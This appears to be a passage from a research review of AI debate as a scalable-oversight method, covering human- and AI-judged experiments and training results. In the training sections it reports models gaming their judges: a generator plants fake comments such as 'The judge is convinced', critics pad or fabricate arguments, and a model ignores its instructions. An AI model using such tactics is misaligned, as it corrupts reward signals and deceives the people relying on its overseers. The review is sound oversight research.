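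The experts also wanted more freedom in how they worked. The lawyer usually starts with a claim and looks for support, while the consultant gathers information first and forms a view from it. The consultant also described coming to understand the documents by organising them, and worried about losing control by handing that work over. If this is common, a judge who receives a finished tree from an AI system may understand the subject less well than one who helped to build a tree, even if the AI system's tree is better.

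These were one-hour guided demonstrations with people the researchers knew professionally, and nobody measured whether GroundWork improved the participants' conclusions. Vink and colleagues acknowledge that the system offers little help with claims that hold only under certain conditions, and that it needs better ways to help users notice missing evidence.

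## Experiments in which people judged debates

Ought's judges saw isolated pieces of an argument, and the opponent could reply only with quotes. In most debate experiments, both sides write their own arguments and the judge reads the whole exchange. The first results with this format were discouraging.

### One and two rounds of argument

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Freelance writers read each story and argued for one of two answers, only one of which was correct. Each argument was at most 500 characters long and came with one to three quotes from the story.

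The judges, 194 workers on Mechanical Turk, had 90 seconds per question and could search the story. On about half of the questions, they were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the story and the quotes, and 71.7% with the story, the quotes and the arguments. The pattern on the other questions was similar, so the quotes improved accuracy but adding the arguments did not improve it further.

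Judges also tended to favour the answer with more quotes. When they could see the arguments too, each extra quote raised an answer's share of the votes by about four percentage points. In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 judges said they had decided to ignore the arguments, either from the start or after finding them misleading.

The writers hadn't seen each other's arguments, so nobody had pointed out the flaws in them. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore added a round of counter-arguments. The 16 judges, chosen because they had done well in a pilot, had five minutes per judgement and could abstain. Without any arguments, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. With both rounds of argument, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. When the researchers penalised wrong answers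 more heavily, judges abstained more and were wrong about 13% of the time with or without the arguments. None of the differences between judging with and without arguments was statistically significant.

Judges who can search the story and already get about 70% of the questions right don't need the debaters much. A fairer test of debate for AI oversight would use judges who could not find the answer themselves.

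### Hiding the story from the judge

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used questions from the same collection but didn't let the judge read the story. Before 91% of the debates, the judge gave each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being correct. The 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's debate team and six of the researchers. On each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, of which 250 could be quotes that the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop.

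Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The consultant had twice as much space per turn as each debater, so debate's advantage didn't come from more text. Debates also took fewer rounds, averaging 2.7 compared with 4.0 for consultancies. However, the difference in accuracy was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the researchers had started collecting debates months before they designed the consultancy condition. Some judgements were also about the same stories, so they weren't fully independent.

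Skilled human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 was much worse at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% when it argued for the right one, perhaps because its false arguments were so easy to spot. With GPT-4, judges were therefore no more accurate in debate (78%) than in consultancy (80%).

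Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model imitating the judge picked the most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. The 60% figure came from a different set of questions, so debate's 28-point gain over no help is approximate. The comparison between debate and consultancy is more reliable because both used the same 47 questions.

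These judges also had a good sense of when they were right. When they read the debate without asking questions, they made 65% of their judgements with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were correct. Combining up to six people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised debate accuracy to between 95% and 98%. But the researchers had selected 21 judges from 30 candidates for agreeing with one another and explaining their decisions well, so a typical group of reviewers might do worse.

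### How much depends on genuine quotes

In both experiments, the judge could trust the quotes. Khan and colleagues warn that a dishonest debater could otherwise invent a different plot. In their survey of 16 judges, 81% said they relied mostly on quotes. In a related test with AI judges, accuracy fell when debaters could not quote the story and rose when they could quote it but not argue. Parrish and colleagues also found in their first experiment that quotes were more useful than arguments.

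Judges' mistakes suggest that an opponent helps by presenting evidence that a dishonest speaker leaves out. In 74% of the wrong verdicts that Khan and colleagues examined from consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. A consultant can quote the story accurately but omit the one passage that proves them wrong. When judges got debates wrong, the most common reason (67% of errors) was that the honest side had chosen its quotes badly. Michael and colleagues similarly found that honest debaters failed to use important evidence in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong.

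Better debaters should make fewer of these mistakes, which is encouraging for debate between advanced AI systems. But this depends on evidence that both sides can show and the judge can verify, such as the result of a software test or published scientific data. There may be no equivalent of a decisive quote when the question is whether an AI system will behave well in a new situation.

Hiding the story also creates a gap in information between judge and debater, but the judge could understand the story if allowed to read it. An AI system that reasons better than its judge might have evidence the judge could not interpret even after seeing it.

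Comparing debate with consultancy also does not show whether judges benefit from seeing both cases or from seeing each side answer the other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which used AI judges, separates the two effects by adding a "double consultancy", in which two advisers argue for opposite answers without seeing each other's case.

### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

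*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which people have strong views. The judges were 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. They decided whether specific claims were true, such as whether cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, citing sources that the researchers had supplied, and the judge could question both copies. Each condition had 448 sessions.

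| Judges | Debate: before → after | Consultancy: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven percentage points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. The paper says that debate helped mainstream judges most, because their final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy, while the gap for sceptics was 4.7 points and not statistically significant. The gap was larger for mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate. When a consultant argued against their correct first answer, only 39.5% of them kept it, compared with 60.9% of sceptics. The difference in debate's advantage over consultancy could be real, but the test of whether that advantage depended on prior belief was inconclusive (p = 0.13).

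The two groups were also almost equally accurate before the debates. Being sceptical about COVID-19 in general evidently didn't make people much worse at judging these claims, so the experiment is a weaker test of whether debate can overcome bias than its design suggests.

The June 2025 version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested climate claims only with AI judges. The abstract of the later conference version also reports results from people who judged climate claims, and gives debate's advantage over consultancy as 4% to 10% across COVID-19 and climate. The overall advantage for COVID-19 was 10 points, so the advantage for climate was presumably closer to 4.

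### Debates about unfamiliar technology

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro and colleagues, October 2026) reports the largest of these experiments by number of judges (507). It covers ten subjects that most people know little about, including supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and 3D-printed human organs.

Participants first chose between two general statements, such as whether or not people have built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. The researchers used this choice to balance each condition between people who chose the true statement and people who chose the false one. Participants then chose between two specific statements. In one example, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that the government had funded research into such flights but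 then decided they weren't viable. After a debate or consultancy, most participants answered the specific question again.

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the debates, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. Each debater had to stay consistent with the general statement on its side, so the one with the false statement in the example had to deny that reliable supersonic aircraft existed. This prevented the two sides from drifting towards the same position in different words.

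Carro and colleagues also controlled for speaking order. If one debater writes first in each round, the second can reply immediately, and earlier research had found that this can bias judges towards the second speaker. Their debaters therefore wrote each round at the same time, seeing only the previous rounds, and the researchers made two versions of every debate with the sides' positions swapped. Khan and colleagues also used simultaneous turns, and found that human judges had little bias towards either position. Michael and colleagues made only the opening statements simultaneous. They assigned debaters to positions at random, so any order effect should not have favoured the truth, though it could have made the results noisier.

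| Condition | Accuracy before | After debate or consultancy | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Debate, majority vote of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
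| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

The improvement from 41.3% to 57.6% is statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests (p = 0.028). Accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4% among people who started with the false general belief, and from 61.7% to 70.2% among those who started with the true one. Neither group's change is significant on its own, because each group had fewer than 50 people.

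Final accuracy in the main debate condition was 57.6%, still not far above the 50% expected from guessing. With 92 people in that condition, the plausible range is roughly 47% to 67%. The debate group also started ten points lower than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. By a rough calculation, the nine-point gap between their final scores could easily have arisen by chance. The evidence for debate in this experiment therefore comes more from the change within the debate group than from the comparison with consultancy.

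These judges did much worse than Khan and colleagues' judges, who reached 88%. Different questions and different people probably account for some of the gap, but the lack of verified quotes may also matter. In the debate about supersonic flight, one side mentioned that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. The other replied that a government can't ban something that doesn't exist. The researchers told participants not to look anything up, so someone who had never heard of Concorde had only the two AI systems' conflicting claims to go on.

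The questions tested specialist facts and needed little multi-step reasoning, as Carro and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers wrote the statements themselves from reliable sources, and no subject experts checked them.

### Votes and discussions among judges

Carro and colleagues produced the voting results by sorting the answers of people who had separately read the same debate into 72 groups of three, not by convening real panels. Most of the gain from voting is to be expected, because if three people are each right 57.6% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority will be right about 61% of the time. Giving more weight to confident people produced the best result, 65.3%, but this was only two more correct groups than with an ordinary majority vote.

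Confident judgements were more often correct. Among people who had read a debate on the question they were answering, 61.3% of all judgements were correct, compared with 74.0% of those made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100.

In another condition, groups of two to four people read the debate and then discussed the question with a neutral coordinator for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy barely changed, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Navajas and colleagues, by contrast, found that discussion improved numerical estimates. A likely reason for the difference is that everyone in Carro and colleagues' groups had just read the same debate, so they had little new information to share.

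People who instead discussed the question with two AI models, one arguing for each answer, also became more confident. The discussion was in effect a second debate, but it added little to the first. Their accuracy rose by about three points, which was not statistically significant.

Discussion can make all-AI panels less accurate. The researchers instructed some judges to start with the true general belief and others with the false one. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%, mostly because panels in which most judges started with the true belief moved away from the right answer. When panels did not have to agree, judges in the minority gave up a correct belief more often than a false one (26% versus 18% in panels of three).

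Panels of seven judges, drawn at random from five models and given different demographic personas, improved from 58% to 64% through discussion. This fits the theory that extra judges help only if they don't all make the same mistakes, although the experiment can't separate the effect of the models from that of the personas. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven made no significant difference.

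### Did debate correct beliefs or entrench them?

An average can rise even if many judges become more attached to a wrong answer. So the table below, calculated from the two papers' figures, separates judges who started with the wrong answer to the specific question from those who started with the right one.

| Experiment | Started wrong, switched to right | Started right, switched to wrong |
|---|---|---|
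| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 45% | 15% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 46% | 31% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 35% | 11% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 41% | 44% |

In both experiments, people who read a debate were about three times as likely to abandon a wrong answer as a right one. Debate therefore corrected more beliefs than it damaged. Consultancy corrected at least as large a share of wrong answers, but it also led many people to abandon right ones. Debate's main advantage over a single adviser seems to be that an opponent makes people less likely to give up a right answer.

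Helping reviewers hold on to justified objections is valuable for AI oversight, where a persuasive system might try to argue them out of those objections. But it is a more modest benefit than correcting people's misconceptions. More than half of the judges who started wrong were still wrong after the debate. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, debate corrected 62% of wrong answers held with low confidence, but only 33% of those held with high confidence.

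Some judges also became entrenched. Mainstream judges who stayed wrong after a COVID-19 debate became about ten points more confident on average, compared with 20 points after consultancy. In Carro and colleagues' consultancies, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 while accuracy fell slightly. In their debates, confidence rose from 58 to 68 and accuracy also rose.

Rahman and colleagues also measured the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and whether the judge was right. Lower scores are better, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. Judges did slightly better than that in debates, scoring 0.231, and much worse in consultancies, scoring 0.335.

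Neither experiment had a group that answered twice without reading anything in between. Some people may have changed their answers just because they had a second chance, particularly if their first answer was a guess. This would not easily explain why debate readers abandoned wrong answers so much more often than right ones, but it makes the exact correction rates less certain.

### What linear debates can show about trees

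None of these experiments used an explicit argument tree or an aggregation rule. The debaters exchanged a few short statements, and the judge read all of them. Khan and colleagues point out that Irving and colleagues' original protocol is stricter, because the judge settles the whole debate by ruling on only one part of the argument. The transcripts in Khan and colleagues' experiments had at most 900 words, short enough for a judge to consider as a whole. The experiments therefore test whether an opponent helps, but provide little evidence about whether a person can safely judge one branch and ignore the rest.

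In Michael and colleagues' debates, judges saw only 3.5% of the story on average, so the debaters had to select what mattered from a much larger body of evidence. In this respect, these debates come closest to the original idea. But judges could still form a general impression of which side seemed honest, and in 13% of the debates they got wrong, they had relied on superficial features of the debaters' behavior.

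When judges can use the whole exchange, an honest debater can also make a mistake and still win. Michael and colleagues chose not to tell judges to punish every exposed lie as severely as possible, because honest debaters sometimes misread the story. In at least one debate, the debater with the correct answer lied deliberately, thinking it would help. If a single disputed point had decided these debates, honest debaters would have lost some that they deserved to win because of their mistakes.

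Khan and colleagues also tested whether judges do better when they can steer a debate. In one version, judges could raise doubts and question either side after each round, much as someone might choose which branch of an argument tree to open. They were as accurate as when they only read the finished debate. They may not have known enough about the story to ask useful questions. If so, that is a reason to leave the choice of branch to the opponent, as the theoretical protocols do.

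Only Carro and colleagues tested whether a verdict on one claim carries over to another. After a debate about one statement, some participants answered a different question on the same subject, such as whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. They were right 58.4% of the time, almost as often as participants who answered the debated question. But this was not significantly better than guessing, and the researchers had designed the two questions to follow from the same general belief. In a real argument tree, sub-claims often depend on one another in less obvious ways.

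Short stories and simple facts also leave little room for obfuscated arguments, in which neither side can find the false step. Khan and colleagues judged only 9% of the debates that led to a wrong verdict to be confusing. A direct test of trees would use harder questions, like those in OpenAI's physics debates, where obfuscated arguments did appear. It would give some judges the full transcript and others only the final disputed claim. If the second group were nearly as accurate, people could supervise much longer arguments than any of these judges had to read.

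## Training experiments with AI models as judges

The AI systems in those debates were not specially trained to debate, but Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method, with the judge's verdict as the reward. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to produce the kinds of answers that scored well. Training this way can expose weaknesses in the judge that might never show up in a few hundred finished debates.

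### Why researchers use AI judges

Training takes more verdicts than people can give. Suppose a training run includes 100,000 answers and needs eight verdicts on each. At five minutes per verdict, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need 33 years. Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe an experiment at Google DeepMind in the blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback.) They point out that a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens. They expect companies to use each generation of models to judge the next, while people design the rules of the debate and audit the results. If they are right, an AI judge in an experiment represents both a human judge and the AI judges that companies will use.

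With AI judges, researchers can choose how much weaker the judge is than the debaters and measure whether the debaters learn to exploit the difference during training. These experiments can't show how well people would judge. A judge and debater from the same family of models may share blind spots that a person doesn't have, and people have weaknesses of their own. People and AI judges can also respond differently to the same debates. Carro and colleagues found that debate improved the judgments of people but not those of weaker AI models.

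### When a critic helps an untrained system

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine sets of questions covering reading, maths, science, logic and images. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and the consultant, and the judge was either the same model or one of three weaker ones. Debate beat consultancy across all the tasks, but consultancy was easy to beat because the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. A harder test is whether a judge does better with a debate than by answering the question without help.

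When the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't, debate passed this test with all but the weakest judge. When nothing was hidden, GPT-3.5 did slightly better with debate and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear gain. The weakest judge did better without debate, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was no weaker than the debaters. Debate may therefore have helped in the earlier experiments with hidden stories largely because the debaters passed on evidence.

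Kenton and colleagues also studied a consultant that defended the answer it would have chosen itself. On text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, that answer was right 84% of the time, but judges found the consultant about as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right. Training on those verdicts would reinforce its mistakes. When the consultant faced an opponent, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also more of the right ones.

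*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. In the experiments, a model solved a programming or logic problem and defended its answer. In the debate condition, a critic also said whether it agreed and why. The judge saw the whole problem and decided whether the answer was correct. The table shows how much the critic changed the judge's score, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers. The last column shows how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the answer themselves.

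| Debaters | Judge | Change in score with a critic | Judge checked: without → with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

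In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised what the critic had written. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only when both conditions are met. This is plausible, but five pairings are too few to establish it, especially since each had either both conditions or neither. The size of the benefit also depends on how the prompts are worded. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell from 14.0 points to 7.3.

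Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and further rounds of argument changed few verdicts. In the successful pairings, the judge's accuracy ended up within three points of the critic's, so a supervisor could have done nearly as well by only asking the critic for its verdict. That would be a simple solution if critics always gave their honest opinion. Nothing in this experiment rewarded them for doing otherwise, but in training a critic gets more reward for winning the debate.

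### What happens as the gap grows

The critic needs to know more than the judge, but if the gap is too large, the judge may be unable to follow the argument. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how oversight deteriorates. They represented each model's general ability with an Elo score, a rating from chess under which a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games out of eleven.

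They then estimated the success rate of a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises one that is stronger still, and every stage must succeed. With a gap of 400 points between the first overseer and the final system, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for a game in which players look for a hidden traitor, 10.0% for finding sabotage in computer code, and 9.4% for a simulated attempt by an AI system to escape. All four rates fell as the gap grew.

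Most of debate's large lead over the other three games comes from the scoring. A judge who guesses at random picks the right side of a debate half the time, but random play almost never wins the other games. At a gap of 400 points, debate was therefore hardly better than guessing.

More encouragingly, Engels and colleagues also found that on three of four sets of questions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. But these debaters were only prompted to be persuasive, and had not had thousands of chances to learn what would mislead a particular judge.

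### Training a generator and a critic together

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that training debaters made a judge more accurate on questions about stories. The researchers assigned each debater an answer to defend. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the paper behind the blog post, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) asked whether debate training improves the AI system's own answers.

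A generator, Alice, solves a competition-style maths problem. A critic, Bob, reads her solution and argues that it is wrong. The judge reads both and decides whether her final answer is correct. It does this eight times, and the votes set the rewards. If six votes favour Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. A single model, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays both roles and is trained on both. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which is not trained. On its own, the judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out test problems. The generator started slightly below that level and soon overtook it.

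The researchers compared debate with two other kinds of training. In one, the judge saw Alice's solution without any criticism. In the other, a program compared her answer with the correct one, to show how much the model could learn from accurate rewards.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

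The model scored 77.3% when trained on true answers, 72.6% when trained with the judge alone, and 74.7% when trained with debate. Debate therefore recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 percentage points the model lost by learning from a fallible judge, or about 45%.

That percentage is less precise than it looks, because it divides one small difference by another and the true-answer figure comes from a single training run. If accuracy with true answers were 75.9%, the lower end of its 95% range, the same 2.1 points would be about two-thirds of the gap. Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge that their statistics treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which overstates the certainty that debate was better.

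The researchers think what happened after the peak matters more. When Alice trained with the judge alone, her rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell. With debate, her accuracy stayed near its highest level. The researchers could see the peak only because they had the true answers. A company training a model to do open-ended research wouldn't have those answers, so it couldn't see when accuracy peaked and wouldn't know when to stop.

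They also tracked how closely the judge's verdicts matched the truth, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. A judge that approved solutions regardless of whether they were right would score about 0, even if most were right. This score declined steadily without a critic and held up for much longer with one.

Alice used crude methods to fool the judge. She inserted comments into her solutions as if the judge or Bob had written them, such as "The judge is convinced". When trained without a critic, she did this in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training. She also used an authoritative tone and declared some problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

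Tricks like these may spread easily because they work on any problem. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the data, learning from true answers carried over much less well to new problems, but the drop was smaller for learning to please the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar from one question to the next, whereas mathematical skill is more specific. If so, a few exploitable problems in a large training set could teach a model tricks that it then uses on many others.

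### Why the critic needed a word limit

Bob learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs with no length limit, his critiques grew longer and longer, and he won on almost every problem because their length swayed the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. If the judge rejects nearly everything, a correct solution earns hardly more reward than a wrong one, so Alice has little to learn from.

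The researchers therefore penalised critiques over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, though Bob could still reason privately at any length. All three limits kept the training stable, but at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. A subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain, so the limit that stops Bob from overwhelming the judge could also stop him from making a good case. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models, debate training will probably lead to judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the players.

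Even with the limit, Bob was not an honest critic. His default instructions were to confirm correct solutions and report only serious flaws, and early in training he often conceded. Later he rarely did, because he earned points only when Alice lost them. He pointed out steps that she had skipped, but also quibbled about the wording of problems.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton mostly accept this behaviour. After training, developers would keep Alice's first answer and discard the rest, so Bob's only job is to improve her answers. They compare him to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. This is a reasonable view of training, but it doesn't help a person who has to read the debate. If Alice and Bob wrote an argument tree, Bob's branches could be full of misleading objections even though training with him had improved Alice's.

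A concurrent experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss also used maths problems and a weaker AI judge. The generator's answers again became more accurate, but the critics learned to condemn nearly every solution in harsh language, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers. In a version with four turns, the critic would first agree with the solution, then attack it in the final turn, when the generator could no longer reply.

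Answers could improve while verdicts got worse because the generator learns from the gap between how often right and wrong answers are accepted. Suppose a harsh critic leads the judge to accept only 40% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Right answers are still accepted four times as often, so the generator learns to solve the problem. A judge who accepted 95% of both would teach it nothing. Wrongly rejecting answers is therefore less harmful in training than wrongly accepting them, as long as right answers still do better on average. But someone who relied on the first judge to choose which research to use would discard most of the good work.

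Kenton and colleagues attribute the different outcomes partly to the choice of problems. The generator in the other experiment could already solve most of the problems it was given, so they think the researchers had to handicap it by restricting its reasoning. Their own problems were harder and their models more capable. The word limits probably also mattered, since without them their critics behaved much like those in the other experiment.

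### An extra round for a weaker judge

The DeepMind researchers tested whether debate can compensate for a poor judge by preventing the judge from reasoning privately and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The judge was then unlikely to solve the problems itself and had to depend on what the debaters wrote.

With the weaker judge, training on Alice's solution alone went wrong sooner than with the stronger one. Adding Bob's critique helped, and letting Alice reply to it helped more. With all three turns, Alice became almost as accurate as she had with the stronger judge and two turns. The reply had made no difference with the stronger judge, whose verdicts were already reliable without it. These results fit the idea that weaker judges benefit more from additional argument, although the researchers tested only two levels of judge ability.

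The arguments were poor. Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem, and she replied in capital letters with accusations of her own. The judge still focused more on the mathematics after she spoke again. Perhaps her reply offset some of Bob's bluffing, even when it was no more honest than his arguments.

In another test, the researchers instructed Alice to give wrong answers. She did so at first, but she soon learned from the rewards to ignore the instruction, and her accuracy reached a similar peak. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild form of misalignment. An AI system that had learned to deceive, or two debaters colluding against the judge, would be much harder to correct.

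### Does the critic have to learn?

Much of the theory assumes that both sides improve together. The research group Arcadia Alignment questioned whether this is necessary. It generated many solutions and critiques for each problem and used the judge's scores to select the most successful ones, which imitates some of the effects of training without training the models.

Selecting solutions that the judge rated highly sometimes made them less accurate. Adding a critic reduced this problem on programming tasks and formal proofs, but selecting the best critiques brought no significant further improvement, so an ordinary critic seemed to be enough. Kenton and colleagues concluded the opposite after preliminary runs in which critics that didn't learn gave results similar to or worse than having no critic.

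Both results are tentative. Arcadia Alignment used only 28 questions in its main analysis and acknowledges that its method could have missed a small benefit. Selecting among existing answers also puts less pressure on the judge than a long training run, in which a generator has time to learn to get past an unchanging critic. That could explain why a learning critic mattered more in the DeepMind experiment.

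Training Bob to recognize wrong answers was also easier than training him to persuade the judge. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded him for classifying Alice's answers correctly, he learned to do it reasonably well. When they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge was either too inconsistent to learn from or too resistant to changing its verdict.

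### Numbered steps and single disputed points

None of these experiments trained AI systems to build a full argument tree, but one came close to testing the basic idea. Kenton and colleagues had Alice write her solution as short, numbered steps so that the judge could check one small piece at a time. Without a critic, accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell faster. The researchers suspect that the format took effort away from the mathematics.

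The result is a reason not to assume that smaller pieces make a judge harder to fool. It is only weak evidence against cross-examination, because no opponent picked out a step and the judge still ruled on the final answer. A judge who found a bad step also had to decide whether the answer was wrong, whereas under cross-examination the bad step would have decided the outcome. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou describe the first end-to-end trial of prover-estimator debate with trained language models. They designed the rewards to follow the theory but still report problems with the incentives.

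In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had advisers collaborate instead of compete. Two advisers who disagree look for the crux, the premise or inference that divides them. After each exchange, each adviser can keep their answer or adopt the other's. If they still disagree after five turns, the judge has a narrower question to settle.

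The researchers tested this without any training, on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions where the advisers initially disagreed and one of them was right.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two separate advisers | 57.0% |
| Collaborative resolution | 62.1% |
| The better adviser alone | 64.6% |

Collaboration beat debate by 12.9 points, but debate did no better here than choosing between the advisers at random. Following the better adviser would have beaten every method, though a supervisor would have to know which adviser was better.

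The judge also had very little to decide. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, the advisers agreed on all but 12 questions, and it accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about whether a weak judge can settle a crux. It mainly shows that two capable models often find the right answer by talking. When they don't, the judge doesn't protect against their error. About a third of the disputes ended with both advisers agreeing on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are honest, but an adviser that wanted to mislead the judge would only have to persuade its partner or pretend to be persuaded.

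### Judging work that has no answer key

A computer can check answers to maths problems and programming tasks, so developers don't need debate to train models on them. Training is harder on questions such as which safety research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI models judge such questions without help from a critic. The models chose between two proposals for AI safety research, and the researchers compared the models' choices with those of experienced people in the field.

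The test has 92 pairs of proposals. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers. Baig and colleagues report that the other models scored as low as about 41%, and that nearly all of them were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. These included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

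Some of the models' errors had little to do with the quality of the research. Swapping the order of the proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. In training, a generator could learn to exploit both biases.

The experts' labels can also be wrong. Before discussing the proposals, researchers agreed only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% for judgments they felt strongly about after a discussion, and the final test kept only pairs with a large difference in scores. A model that disagreed with a label could be right, but nobody would know until someone had done the research.

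The low scores are a problem for debate because they affect critics as well as judges. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. If the best available model agrees with experts 60% of the time and most others are close to guessing, few critics have much of an advantage over the judge.
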